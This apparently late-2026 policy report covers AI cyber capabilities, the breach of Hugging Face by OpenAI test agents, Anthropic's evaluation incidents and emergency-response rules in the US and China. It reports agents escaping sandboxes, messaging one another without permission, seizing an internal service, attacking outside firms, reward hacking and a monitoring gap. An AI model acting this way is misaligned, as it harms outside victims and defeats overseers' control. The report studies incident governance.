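Epoch AI estimates that open-weight models trail the best closed ones by about 4 months in general ability. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, found that GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model of June 2026, was similar in overall ability to GPT-5.2, released six months earlier. For cyber skills, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts GLM-5.2 about 4 months behind on short tasks and nearly 7 behind on simulated network attacks. The gap had been 6 to 10 months for most of 2025.

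With a lag of 4 to 7 months from 7 April, the period would have ended between early August and early November 2026. AISI warns against using its result this way, because Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were unusually large jumps that open developers might take longer to repeat. In June, Anthropic guessed that many other companies would have comparable models in 6 to 12 months, or between December 2026 and June 2027. The earliest date is the safest for defenders to plan around, since finishing too soon does little harm.

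Even 4 months looks long enough to patch a single flaw. Anthropic puts the average time to write a patch for a serious flaw at two weeks, and users then have to install it. In October, Infosecurity Magazine reported a statement by the UK's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, that a central monitoring service had helped cut the time to fix identified weaknesses in government systems from 50 days to eight. A week later, the magazine reported a finding by the credit-rating company Moody's that exploited flaws typically take three months to patch. These figures measure slightly different things, so the sums below are rough.

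| Time to install the patch | Total, with two weeks to write it | Days to spare in 4 months | Days to spare in 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 days | 22 days | About 100 | About 190 |
| 50 days | 64 days | About 55 | About 145 |
| 90 days | 104 days | About 15 | About 105 |

Most flaws in open-source software wait in a queue, whereas the table assumes that someone starts on them at once. At the ledger's average of 31 fixes a month, maintainers would need 13 years to clear the 4,866 open reports, and at twice that rate they would need more than six years. The UK's improvement would shorten the last stage for its own departments, but it would not help with flaws that no maintainer has looked at yet.

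Anthropic tied the end of the restriction to its own safeguards, not to progress on repairs. It said in May and again on 2 June that no developer had safeguards strong enough for a general release. Later in June it released Claude Fable 5, which made a model of this class broadly available but blocked cyber work that could help attackers as well as defenders. If those blocks hold, the general release may not have shortened the time defenders have for repairs. But a rule based on safeguards alone would allow release even if defenders had patched nothing.

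### Who gets the head start

Anthropic, a private company, decided whose software to protect first, and several of its choices were large customers or partners. It could argue that somebody had to choose quickly, and that repairing widely used software protects everyone who runs it. That argument is much stronger for a browser that updates itself than for a hospital with software written for it alone. Anthropic has suggested that an independent body might eventually run such projects. Government involvement brings its own difficulties. Infosecurity Magazine reports that the Trump administration temporarily blocked testing bodies outside the United States from examining frontier models.

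Small organisations were in a weaker position from the start. In June, Anthropic estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would need the most advanced tools. At the time, about 200 organisations had them. The Cloud Security Alliance and two other security bodies said in a joint report, quoted by CyberScoop, that organisations were "likely to be overwhelmed" by attackers who exploit flaws faster than defenders can patch them.

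Anthropic has widened access in two ways. Its *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) describes security products that run the model in the background. Customers receive a suggested patch or an alert but cannot ask the model for an attack. Since 6 October, individuals and small firms have also been able to apply for direct access under the *Cyber Verification Program*. The lowest tier covers defensive work, and Anthropic aims to decide on those applications within two days. The middle tier allows authorised test attacks. The highest, to which Glasswing members are moving, covers tests on systems such as power grids, and Anthropic reviews those applications with the US government. Applicants must prove who they are and meet security rules that tighten in December. The rules make account theft less likely but favour organisations that already have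 security staff.

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra widely but kept its most advanced cyber functions for a few testers. This gives ordinary users the benefits sooner, but the public depends on refusals and filters for protection from the first day. Anthropic's April restriction needed no such filters, but it shut out most defenders too. With Fable 5, Anthropic moved to an arrangement much like OpenAI's.

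The hardest objection to answer is that patches reveal flaws. An attacker can compare the old code with the new, find the flaw that was fixed, and attack anyone who hasn't installed the update. Models like Mythos Preview make this faster and cheaper, so a project that produces thousands of patches could temporarily leave users who are slow to update worse off. Anthropic acknowledges that the period between a patch's release and its installation is dangerous. It normally withholds details for about 45 days after a patch appears, and for many unpatched flaws it has published only a cryptographic hash, a short code that can later prove what Anthropic knew without revealing it now. These measures keep attackers from learning the details from Anthropic's reports, but attackers can still work them out from the patches.

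Leaving the flaws alone would be worse if attackers would find them within months anyway. Whether early patching helps an organisation then depends mostly on how fast it installs updates. Attackers have little time against a department that takes eight days, but a company that takes three months may still be exposed well after the details are public. For such a company, Anthropic recommends measures that work even when patches are late, such as multi-factor authentication, safer default settings and thorough logs.

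## The Hugging Face breach of July 2026: which responses had been prepared

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was measuring how well its models could carry out cyberattacks and had switched off their usual safeguards to test their full abilities (OpenAI, 2026). One model was GPT-5.6 Sol. The other, which did most of the damage, was a research model that OpenAI never meant to release. The agents left their isolated test environment, reached the internet and attacked Hugging Face to look for the test's answers.

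OpenAI already had security staff on call, an AI Safety Incident Response Plan and its Preparedness Framework. But the framework ties the company's obligations to what a model can do, and it called for very little of what OpenAI did over the next seven weeks.

### From the breach to the restart

| Date | Step | Days since 11 July | Did the Preparedness Framework call for it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack | 5 | Not OpenAI's decision |
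| 19 July | A security tool alerts OpenAI to unusual activity on its own systems | 8 | No, this was ordinary security monitoring |
| 20 July | OpenAI links its agents to the attack, tells Hugging Face and stops the test | 9 | No |
| 25 July | OpenAI stops all training and use of the research model | 14 | No |
| 18 August | OpenAI announces a two-week pause in some training | 38 | Only in part |
| 26 August | OpenAI and two outside groups publish reports | 46 | No |
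| 28 August | OpenAI restarts its largest training run | 48 | No, OpenAI set the conditions afterwards |

Some of the early steps are standard in any company's security response, and OpenAI's incident plan may have specified them.

Hugging Face's security staff detected and stopped the intrusion themselves, with help from open-source AI models. OpenAI did not yet know that its agents were responsible. On 17 July, according to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), it contacted Hugging Face as a customer to find out whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. Two days later, activity inside OpenAI's network triggered an alert. Investigators then found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of the credentials.

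OpenAI's alert came eight days after the breach began, and attribution took only one more day. Without the alert, OpenAI would probably still have learned of its connection to the breach, because Hugging Face had found the name of an OpenAI server while investigating, but all the investigative work would then have been done by the victim.

OpenAI stopped the test and restricted network access on 20 July. By 23 July staff had reported that the whole family of research models was shut down, but on 29 July they found and shut down another version that was still in light use. An up-to-date list of every running copy would have made a shutdown order much easier to carry out.

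OpenAI already had an access programme for defenders. It added Hugging Face to the programme so that Hugging Face's staff could use cyber-capable models to improve their defences, but this helped only after the attack.

On 18 August, OpenAI announced a pause in reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, on the latest models it planned to release. It cited the breach and the possibility that Astra was Critical in cybersecurity. In its framework, OpenAI had committed to halt only for Critical models, which gave some basis for a pause over Astra but not over an accident. OpenAI delayed its largest planned run for longer, while staff used smaller experiments to check the models' behaviour and the new safeguards. When it announced this delay, it did not name a test result that would end it. OpenAI restarted the run on 28 August.

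Outsiders can check only part of this account. OpenAI commissioned an independent analysis from METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, but Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI asked them to examine only events from 7 to 13 July. Their 91-page report therefore covers the agents' behaviour during the attack, but not the earlier warnings or the company's response.

### Warnings in May and June

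OpenAI had several earlier chances to stop. On 8 May an agent in a training run tried to get around a block on internet access and failed. Later that month, about six weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, other agents succeeded, and an internal team noticed some of this activity, including messages that agents were leaving for one another without permission.

On 27 June a security tool flagged agents probing OpenAI's research network. Responders traced the activity to a cyber evaluation and recognised that agents were passing messages, but on-call staff advised that the test need not stop. On 5 July, after an outage, a further investigation found that agents had taken control of an internal service. Staff took the service offline and blocked the weaknesses they had found. They restarted the cyber evaluations on 7 July, and the agents reached the internet again the next day.

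Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) says OpenAI missed or failed to act on these warning signs. Better monitoring would have helped only with the signs it missed. On 27 June the warning reached people who could investigate it, but they judged that the test could continue. On 5 July the leaders handling the incident did not understand the importance of the agents' messages, although other employees had seen them weeks before. OpenAI needed an incident trigger that fired when an agent crossed a boundary, and a rule for alerting someone who could stop the run.

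OpenAI has since adopted something close to this. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), it promises clearer rules on when staff must escalate a concern, who can stop a run and who can approve its restart. When monitoring detects a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it pages researchers and security engineers, who are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI's wording leaves the pause to staff, with fully automatic shutdown as a later goal, although Fortune describes the pause as automatic.

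Under the new rule, someone has to show that it is safe to continue the test, whereas in June someone had to decide that the danger justified stopping it. False alarms will interrupt harmless work, but pausing one run for a few hours does little harm compared with a breach, so the cost-loss rule supports pausing even when most alerts are false.

OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring of the agents' written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach, leaving ample time to respond under a 30-minute rule. The estimate is probably generous, because OpenAI made the monitors better at spotting this kind of behaviour after studying the incident. A different kind of escape might be harder to catch.

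### Why a capability level did not cover the accident

OpenAI already treated GPT-5.6 Sol as High in cybersecurity, but its duties at that level concern release and theft. The accident happened before release, and nobody was trying to steal the model. A rule about release would never have applied to the research model, because OpenAI never planned to release it. Only the Critical level required safeguards against severe harm during development, and OpenAI had not rated either model Critical.

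A trigger based on a measurement also requires a test to be run first. The breach happened during the kind of test OpenAI uses to measure how dangerous its models are, so the company needed protections in place before it had the result. Good elicitation increased the risk because OpenAI let models without safeguards work on hard hacking problems for a long time, and an escape would do the most damage under those conditions.

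The score measures what a model can do, so even a perfect score would not have predicted an accident that depended on how the agents behaved under particular conditions. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another during the incident. Agents that could not solve a task rarely gave up, and some tried increasingly risky ways to get the answer.

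After the incident, OpenAI built an evaluation of how readily its models attack infrastructure during this kind of test. It found that this tendency could fall more than a hundredfold when the models ran with ChatGPT's instructions and surrounding software. A model's capability level would be the same with or without them.

A better trigger for this kind of accident would therefore depend on the planned activity. Before a test, a developer can check whether the model has hacking tools, its safeguards are off, some tasks may be impossible and anyone is watching in real time. If the answers are worrying, the developer can require stronger isolation and a person ready to stop the run, whatever the model scored last time. OpenAI has moved some way towards this by requiring monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools.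 It also said on 18 August that it needed an approach that went beyond the current Preparedness Framework.

### Anthropic finds three incidents of its own

OpenAI disclosed its responsibility on 21 July, which prompted Anthropic to check its own tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 past runs. The review began on 23 July. That day Anthropic found runs in which Claude might have reached the internet, and it stopped all cyber evaluations. By the next day it had identified three incidents, the earliest from April.

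Claude had broken into the real systems of three organisations. The tests ran in an environment supplied by a partner company, Irregular. Anthropic had told the models that the environment had no internet access, but it did, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular. In the most serious case, Claude got into a database with several hundred rows of a real company's data. Anthropic tried to notify the three organisations on 27 July but reached only two, neither of which had noticed the intrusion.

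Anthropic acted quickly once it looked, but the first incident had gone unnoticed for about three months. The American congressman Greg Casar (2026) wrote to Anthropic's chief executive that nothing in the company's answers suggested its own systems would ever have caught the incidents. That is a fair inference, since a competitor's disclosure prompted the search. Casar also complained that Anthropic had not fully answered his question about when staff must escalate an incident to leadership. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) also concluded from that summer's incidents that detection after the fact would not be enough, and called for real-time oversight and clear response plans.

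According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company responded by pausing outside cyber evaluations of its unreleased models and, more briefly, its own cyber evaluations. It also paused higher-risk reinforcement learning for several weeks while it built a classifier that blocks a model's attempt to escape, ends the task and alerts a person. Most of this training had resumed by 31 August, but some environments still needed a manual review or a newer classifier. Pausing the evaluations created a safety risk, because a developer that relies on measured triggers gets no early warning about cyber capabilities while the tests are off.

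Anthropic could have avoided much of this with simpler precautions. It acknowledges that checking every internet connection before the tests and monitoring them in real time would have helped reveal the problem sooner. It now asks partners that test unreleased models with reduced safeguards to verify isolation before each evaluation and confirm that the task can be solved.

In early April, Anthropic began reassigning about 150 product engineers because its security team thought the company's exposure was growing faster than its defences. The reassignment, which Anthropic described in the same August post, was not a response to these incidents. Researchers also moved from training to safeguards, and product teams paused most new features. Most teams had met their criteria for returning to normal work by early summer, before Anthropic knew that any of its models had broken into a real company.

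So Anthropic had committed substantial resources in advance, with a clear rule for ending the effort, and the incidents still happened. Anthropic said the effort had "missed" evaluations, especially those in partners' environments. More engineers would not have helped unless somebody had included those evaluations in their work. Anthropic also later wrote that its pre-release audits of its models' behaviour had not revealed misalignment of this severity.

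Other problems that Anthropic caught earlier were easier to correct. In February, staff saw Mythos Preview learning to earn rewards without doing its assigned tasks properly, so they discarded three days of training and resumed from an earlier version. In April, Anthropic froze changes to its training environments for about a month and found problems in more than 10% of them. It suspects this work prevented worse incidents, which is plausible but hard to prove. To test the idea, researchers trained a model on 80 flawed environments. In simulations, it broke out of its test environment and attacked outside systems, while the company's released models did not misbehave to the same degree.

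### The September pause and GPT-6.1 Astra

In September another OpenAI research model gained limited internet access through a configuration error. OpenAI contained the incident and paused training of its most capable models. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that training and internal use resumed on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began. OpenAI did not announce the restart until 23 October.

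Before restarting, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of its research environments. The agents escaped, moved between systems and reached the live internet. OpenAI then repaired the weaknesses, tightened its network restrictions and improved its monitoring and shutdown systems. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI also barred internet access. OpenAI had a much better basis for restarting than it did on 7 July, when it repaired the known weaknesses and the agents found a different way out within a day.

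OpenAI said its testers had found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors. This narrow assurance does not rule out routes that are harder to exploit, and it depends on the monitors working. On 22 October, METR and Redwood reported that an earlier pilot review had found a weakness that could have let agents keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI said it had since patched all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but the two groups had not verified the repairs. OpenAI had both chosen the standard and judged that it had met it, as it had with Astra in August.

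OpenAI also shelved a planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. OpenAI was responding to measured behaviour rather than capability, and it acted before customers could use the model. But holding back a release does not protect outsiders from a model that escapes during testing, so OpenAI still needs the controls on its research environments.

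The pauses appear to have taken up less computing time than a year of constant monitoring would. OpenAI estimates that monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the work it checks, so a year of monitoring uses as much as about 73 days of that work. The two pauses lasted 14 and 11 days. The comparison is rough, because the pauses covered different work and the largest run waited longer, but it suggests that a company counting only its own computing time might prefer an occasional pause to constant monitoring. That calculation leaves out the harm a breach does to its victims. OpenAI has informed more than 100 organisations of unauthorised activity by its agents, and none of them had any say in how much OpenAI spent on prevention.

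### The ten federal practices

On 16 October 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), National Security Agency (NSA) and Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published guidance on such incidents. The agencies call AI "super intelligence", or SI. According to ExecutiveGov, a recent executive order requires federal agencies to use this term in official communications and in documents whose wording is not set by statute.

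The guidance concerns what the agencies call an SI control incident. According to The National Law Review, this is when one or more agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the rules, controls or security measures their operator uses to limit the task or keep people in charge. An action is uninstructed if neither the operator nor an attacker directed it. An event that falls short of an incident is a near miss if it posed a foreseeable or imminent risk of one.

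By these definitions, the failed attempt to reach the internet on 8 May looks like a near miss, and the successful ones later that month look like control incidents. All of these came weeks before any outside company suffered serious harm. Anthropic's cases are harder to classify because it had told its models to attack a target and set no limits on where they could look, so it could argue that they were following instructions. But the definition includes implicit limits, and the guidance lists exploiting a weakness caused by human error as an example of a control incident. Breaking into an unrelated company through a connection left open by mistake would probably qualify.

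The ten practices fall into five phases. Several of them address specific failures in OpenAI's response.

| Phase | Examples of what the agencies recommend | What happened at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare | Score severity, hold drills and assess the risk before a run | On-call staff let the test continue on 27 June |
| Detect | Monitor agents' actions and reasoning, and test the monitors | The monitors of agents' reasoning did not run on this test |
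| Respond | Shut down affected agents automatically and pause similar ones | Staff shut down one related version only on 29 July |
| Recover | Check that the new controls would have stopped the incident | Tests resumed on 7 July and agents reached the internet on 8 July |
| Report | Notify affected parties and share near misses with the government | OpenAI told Hugging Face on 20 July, the day it made the connection |

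Severity scoring gives staff an agreed way to rank an event, so an employee on call does not have to invent a standard. It works as a trigger only if each score is tied to an action, such as stopping a run. Drills can show whether staff know how to carry out that action and can reach the person with authority to approve it. A drill that asked OpenAI's staff to find and stop every copy of one model might have exposed the problem they met in July.

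The agencies also recommend that a developer start or resume a training run, evaluation or deployment only if senior leadership is satisfied with the risk. One assessment may cover several runs, which limits the paperwork but could let a risky test through under a general approval. The Vanguard USA notes that the agencies also want independent outside auditors to assess the controls and the monitoring. That would help because the executives who give approval are usually under pressure to finish the model. The executives also need the right information, and their approval on 7 July would have achieved little unless somebody had told them what staff had seen in May.

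Recovery after an incident in training needs care because the model may have learned from the incident. OpenAI's research model had trained during the weeks when agents could pass messages and reach the internet. After staff repaired the system, its agents found a new way to do both. The agencies therefore advise developers to choose recovery methods that neither reinforce the unwanted behaviour nor make it harder to detect. Anthropic had a similar concern when it adapted its classifier for training, since a model that loses rewards whenever a monitor catches it may learn to evade the monitor.

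The practices are voluntary and, unlike the California proposal, give no official the power to stop a run. The National Law Review's contributors still expect the practices to become a benchmark for judging whether a developer acted reasonably, which could affect contracts, insurance and lawsuits.

Federal work on the subject had begun before the breach. The White House called for it in its AI Action Plan of July 2025. *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026) outlined the problem for NIST on 14 May 2026, when OpenAI's agents were already leaving one another messages. The agencies published the practices five months later. By then, OpenAI and Anthropic had written many of the same rules for themselves.

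## China: AI in the national emergency response system

Each developer is free to ignore the American practices of October 2026. China handles emergencies through a state system, built for floods, epidemics and industrial accidents, that sets out in advance which officials take charge and what they may commandeer. AI has been on the list of hazards those officials monitor since February 2025. It is much less clear which test result or incident would lead them to use their powers.

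### Warning colours and incident levels

The National People's Congress' Emergency Response Law (*中华人民共和国突发事件应对法*, 2024) divides emergency work into four phases: prevention and preparation, monitoring and early warning, response and rescue, and recovery and reconstruction. It also grades natural disasters, accidents and public health emergencies as particularly major, major, fairly major or ordinary, based on how much harm they do to society and how far they reach.

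The details are in the National Emergency Response Plan, which the Communist Party's Central Committee and the State Council, China's cabinet, issued to replace a 2005 plan. Its main text appears in Xinhua's *中共中央 国务院印发《国家突发事件总体应急预案》*.

Under the plan, local governments at county level and above issue warnings when an emergency is about to happen or has become more likely. The warnings are blue, yellow, orange or red, with red the most serious. This is a forecast trigger, although the plan gives no probability and leaves the boundaries between colours to the State Council or a department it chooses. Each warning gives the type of hazard, the start time, the area at risk and the precautions people should take. Officials can then evacuate residents, move rescue teams and supplies into place and, if necessary, close schools and halt work or transport. If they judge that the event is about to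 happen, they start the emergency response before it does. They must lift the warning once the danger has passed.

Once an event has happened, officials make a first judgement of its level, which normally decides who takes command.

| Level on first judgement | Who normally takes command |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | County |
| Fairly major | City |
| Major or particularly major | Province |

A higher tier of government steps in when an emergency crosses boundaries or is more than the local government can handle. For particularly major emergencies, the central leadership makes the main decisions and can set up a national command that includes ministries, the army and the affected provinces. Governments can requisition property from companies and individuals, and must pay compensation if they lose or damage it. In principle, officials might use these powers to take over a developer's servers or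 halt its service, but the plan does not mention AI models or computing power in this context.

Two of the plan's rules would suit AI well. Officials must immediately report any event that could grow into a major one, whatever its current level. They should also raise the level of response "decisively" for extreme events that are improbable but very dangerous. The first rule could cover the theft of a model's weights, which may do no visible harm for months, though someone would first have to recognise that an event had taken place.

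Whoever starts a response also ends it, once the work is finished or the threat is under control. Most AI companies' frameworks are less clear about who has the authority to end an emergency.

### How AI entered the system

The plan mentions AI once, including "AI security" in a long list of things to monitor, along with the weather, earthquakes, infectious diseases, crop pests and unusual movements in finance. Its types of emergency do not include AI security, but they do include cybersecurity, data security and information security incidents, as kinds of accident. The Cyberspace Administration of China coordinates the response to these incidents and would probably handle most AI incidents too. The health authorities would handle an epidemic that someone had started with a model's help. If a model escaped its developer's control, it might not be clear which body was responsible until the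 model caused a recognisable kind of damage.

*Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) takes the listing as a sign that the authorities are seriously considering catastrophic risks from AI. The listing is weak evidence for this, because the same list includes crop pests. The paper also cites better evidence. In April 2025, President Xi Jinping told a Politburo study session that China should "establish systems for technical monitoring, early risk warning and emergency response" for AI. The national cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, also names loss of human control and help with weapons of mass destruction as risks in its AI Safety Governance Framework, though the framework is not binding.

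The national plan leaves the conditions for starting a national response to separate plans for each kind of hazard. One such plan is the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology's *工业和信息化领域数据安全事件应急预案（试行）*. It defines a data security incident as tampering, destruction, leaks or illegal use that does harm, sets criteria for four levels and puts a named leadership group in charge. It is unknown whether the government has a comparable plan for AI emergencies as a whole.

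### Grading an incident

TC260 adopted a narrower guide for generative AI services in September 2025. According to Digital Policy Alert's *National Cybersecurity Standardisation Technical Committee adopted guide on generated AI service security* (2025), providers should write response plans for different kinds and levels of incident, set up automatic alerts and form a response team. The guide also recommends training and drills. Providers should report incidents of level 3 and above immediately and handle lesser ones through routine reports.

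According to *China issues emergency-response guidelines for AI-service security incidents* (MLex, 2025), the guide sorts incidents into ten categories, such as harmful content, data leaks and cyberattacks. Severity depends on factors including "the importance of the affected AI services and data" and the seriousness of business losses. *China's TC260 issues draft guidelines for generative AI security-emergency response* (MLex, 2024) reported that TC260's draft used the same four levels as the emergency law.

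Suppose eleven hospitals in one city use an AI assistant to summarise patients' records, and an attacker tampers with the model behind it. For nine hours the assistant leaks records and puts wrong doses into some summaries. Nurses catch the errors, nobody is hurt, and the hospitals work on paper for two days.

| Factor | Assessment |
|---|---|
| Importance of the service and data | High, because hospitals depend on the summaries and the data are medical records |
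| Business losses | Moderate, with two days of slower work and the cost of repairs |
| Harm to society and reach, from the emergency law | Limited to one city, with no injuries but a serious loss of privacy |

"Fairly major" seems the most reasonable rating for the incident. If that is level 3, with level 1 the most severe, the provider should report the incident immediately. Under the national plan, the city would take command at the same level. An official who gave more weight to the medical records could rate the incident "major", which would put the province in charge. The provider's own rating would not necessarily decide who takes command, because the guide comes from a standards committee, while the State Council or a department it chooses sets the levels that determine command.

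These factors all describe an incident that is already affecting a service, its data or the public. They work much less well for a dangerous ability that a developer has found in testing but nobody has yet used.

### Safety policies as the missing mechanism

*Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (Zhang and colleagues, first published in November 2025) argues that China has a sound structure for emergencies but lacks concrete ways to reduce catastrophic AI risk during research and development. Providers of public generative AI services that could influence opinion must already register their models and pass a security assessment. The April 2025 standard for these assessments lists 31 risks in areas such as content, discrimination, individual rights and reliability.

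Zhang and colleagues propose filling the gap with frontier safety policies, their term for frameworks like those of Anthropic and Google DeepMind. They assign measures to each phase of the emergency system.

| Phase | Developers | Government and others |
|---|---|---|
| Prevention and preparation | Set capability thresholds and the safeguards each one requires; share information about threats | Open a direct channel for reports; help to develop standard tests |
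| Monitoring and early warning | Test models regularly; watch for suspicious requests | Work with computing providers to detect models that are copying themselves |
| Response and rescue | Fix the fault, restrict access to the model and report the incident | Send experts vetted in advance; have computing providers cut off hardware |
| Recovery and reconstruction | Investigate without assigning blame; revise the safety policy | Join exercises based on past incidents and near misses |

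Safety policies mainly cover the first two phases. The government could make them compulsory by refusing to register a model unless its developer had such a policy and had tested the model for catastrophic risks. The policy would have to name several thresholds beyond the model's present abilities and the safeguards for each. Regulators could set the thresholds themselves or, as in California, leave them to developers. TC260 has considered similar risks before, telling developers in its February 2024 draft of the security requirements to pay attention to models that might copy themselves, write malware or help make biological or chemical weapons.

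Using the register is the best part of the proposal, because officials already control it and a developer needs their approval before offering a public service. Voluntary promises have had a poor record in China and elsewhere. Eight of the 20 companies that promised at the Seoul summit of May 2024 to publish safety frameworks had not done so by the time Zhang and colleagues wrote, including the Chinese developers MiniMax, Zhipu and 01.AI. A survey by Concordia AI, a Beijing-based social enterprise, found that only three of 13 Chinese developers had published results of risk evaluations.

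However, registration comes too late to address dangers from a company's internal work, such as the test that led to the Hugging Face breach. The government would need a separate rule for internal testing and use.

### From a test score to a public warning

Zhang and colleagues compare capability tests to the instruments the China Earthquake Administration uses to watch for earthquakes. But unlike the administration, an AI developer may lose money if it reports a high test result.

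Suppose a developer in Hangzhou finds that its unreleased model has passed an alert threshold for help with biological weapons. No service has failed and nobody has been harmed, so officials would have very little to grade using the severity factors in TC260's guide. The duty to report an event that could become major may not apply either, because a test score is not clearly an event. The city could still issue a warning on the ground that an emergency had become more likely. But it would have to name an area at risk and tell people what to do, even though the model could help an attacker anywhere and Hangzhou's residents could do nothing about it. Attackers might also learn from a public notice which model was worth stealing.

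A confidential warning would be more useful if it went to people who could act on it, such as companies that make DNA to order, hospitals and computing providers. The reporting channel that Zhang and colleagues propose would be a start. Officials would also need a deadline for developers' reports, an office with the expertise to judge them, and a list of measures to take for each result. Otherwise a developer could apply its own safeguards correctly while everyone else remained unprepared.

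During the response phase, a developer can restrict a model that runs on its own servers, but it cannot recall an open-weight model such as GLM-5.2 once people have downloaded it. The plan also requires officials to declare a threat under control before they end a response, and it is unclear when they could do so for a threat from an open-weight model. Most of the protection against these models therefore has to come before release, which strengthens the case for compulsory testing.

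Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that safety policies work best against risks that developers can anticipate and measure. They also expect problems in a mixed system, where companies that audit themselves may underreport and governments may impose rigid rules. They see Anthropic's decision to drop its promise to pause as a reason to put such commitments into law. Companies would then no longer be free to withdraw a commitment, but the regulator would still depend on their tests unless it ran its own.

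### Yellow lines and red lines

A Chinese framework already contains the kind of thresholds that Zhang and colleagues want. Concordia AI and Shanghai AI Laboratory, a nonprofit research institute, published the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in July 2025 as a model for other developers. It has three tiers of risk, separated by yellow and red lines, and covers cyberattacks, biological threats and loss of control.

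A yellow line is an early warning, much like Google DeepMind's alert threshold. A developer whose model approaches one should strengthen its protections and obtain further oversight before continuing. A red line marks unacceptable risk, and crossing it can lead to restrictions on further development or public release. These colours do not correspond to those in the national plan, where a yellow warning is the second lowest of four levels and is issued by a local government. A yellow line applies to a single model and is not an official warning.

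The framework also asks developers to predict a model's abilities before building it, using scaling laws, which relate performance to the computing power and data used in training. A developer could use this prediction to start preparing safeguards before the model exists. Tests before release and monitoring afterwards would then show whether the prediction was right.

It is harder to measure how close a model is to a red line than to define the line. Zhang and colleagues quote one red line in biology as "lowering barriers to acquiring and proliferating harmful biological agents". The framework's tests for this risk include WMDP-Bio and LAB-Bench, two sets of questions about biology. A high score on such questions is a good reason to investigate further, but it can't show by itself that the model has crossed the line.

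### Ranking risks by urgency and consequence

Officials with limited staff also have to choose which AI risks to prepare for first. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), written by a Chinese team with contributors from Chinese and foreign companies and universities, ranks situations on two scales. Urgency depends on how much harm is already happening, how fast it spreads and how little time remains to intervene. Consequence depends on how far the harm could reach, how long it could last and whether anyone could reverse it.

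| | Limited, correctable consequences | Wide or lasting consequences |
|---|---|---|
| **Low urgency** | Routine management and periodic review | Long-term monitoring and early adjustment |
| **High urgency** | Rapid response to contain the harm | Tests and safeguards before deployment, with ways to intervene afterwards |

By these criteria, a wave of voice-cloning fraud would call for a rapid response, while a gradual loss of entry-level jobs would call for long-term monitoring. A model that could help somebody start an epidemic falls in the last category, where responses include dangerous-capability tests, thresholds set in advance and the option of postponing release. A risk's ranking can change as models spread or safeguards improve, so officials should review it regularly.

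The ranking is qualitative, and the team deliberately sets no numerical thresholds. It helps officials decide what sort of response to prepare, but two officials could rank the same risk differently, and neither the ranking nor a change in it releases any money. It could also delay preparation for risks that are still some way off. If a dangerous capability is two years away, the risk looks less urgent because no harm is happening yet and there is still time to intervene, so it might receive only monitoring. A government should be using those two years to hire evaluators and build laboratories. The World Internet Conference team partly guards against this mistake by advising caution over any advance that could lead to AI far more capable than people, but a ranking for planners should also account for how long the preparations would take.

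### Money, drills and the OpenClaw warnings

The national plan requires local governments to budget for emergency work, and finance and audit departments to check the spending. The bodies that write emergency plans must hold regular drills, and officials who neglect them can face penalties. These duties apply to emergencies in general. It is unknown how much money, if any, the government has set aside for AI emergencies, whether any official body has rehearsed one, or whether anyone has activated the national plan because of AI.

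The World Internet Conference team assessed 24 countries using public information up to the end of August 2026. At most seven of them (fewer than 30%) had reasonably stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. The team also found clear gaps in emergency response, learning from past incidents and cross-border exercises.

China's emergency response system came closest to a live test in early 2026, when OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, spread rapidly through the country's technology companies and local governments. According to Zhang and colleagues, central regulators moved quickly to restrict its use in state-owned enterprises and government agencies, citing data security. The national computer emergency team warned that the agent could misunderstand an instruction and delete emails or important production data. The industry ministry's vulnerability database carried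 a warning about malicious takeover, and an industry alliance told organisations to monitor the agent in real time and shut it down when they detected a risk.

Chinese regulators could therefore act on an AI risk before it caused a catastrophe, and without a capability score. They had unusually direct influence over the use of OpenClaw because many of its users worked for the state. Restricting private users or withdrawing a program that anyone could copy would have been much harder. The warnings also concerned deleted files and hijacked accounts, which cybersecurity agencies already know how to handle. For these reasons, the case is weak evidence of how the system would cope with a model that could help make a weapon. Officials would then have to act on a developer's test result before anyone had seen any damage.

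## The European Union and the United States: forecasts, incident reports and shutdown orders in law

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI asks companies to estimate when their models will become more dangerous, which China's emergency plan does not do. The European Commission published the Code in July 2025 to explain how developers can meet their duties under the EU's AI Act. The Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", meaning dangers serious enough to affect the whole European market, and to report serious incidents. Signing the Code is voluntary, but a company that refuses, as Meta did in 2025, has to show in some other way that it obeys the Act.

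### Risk tiers and a required forecast

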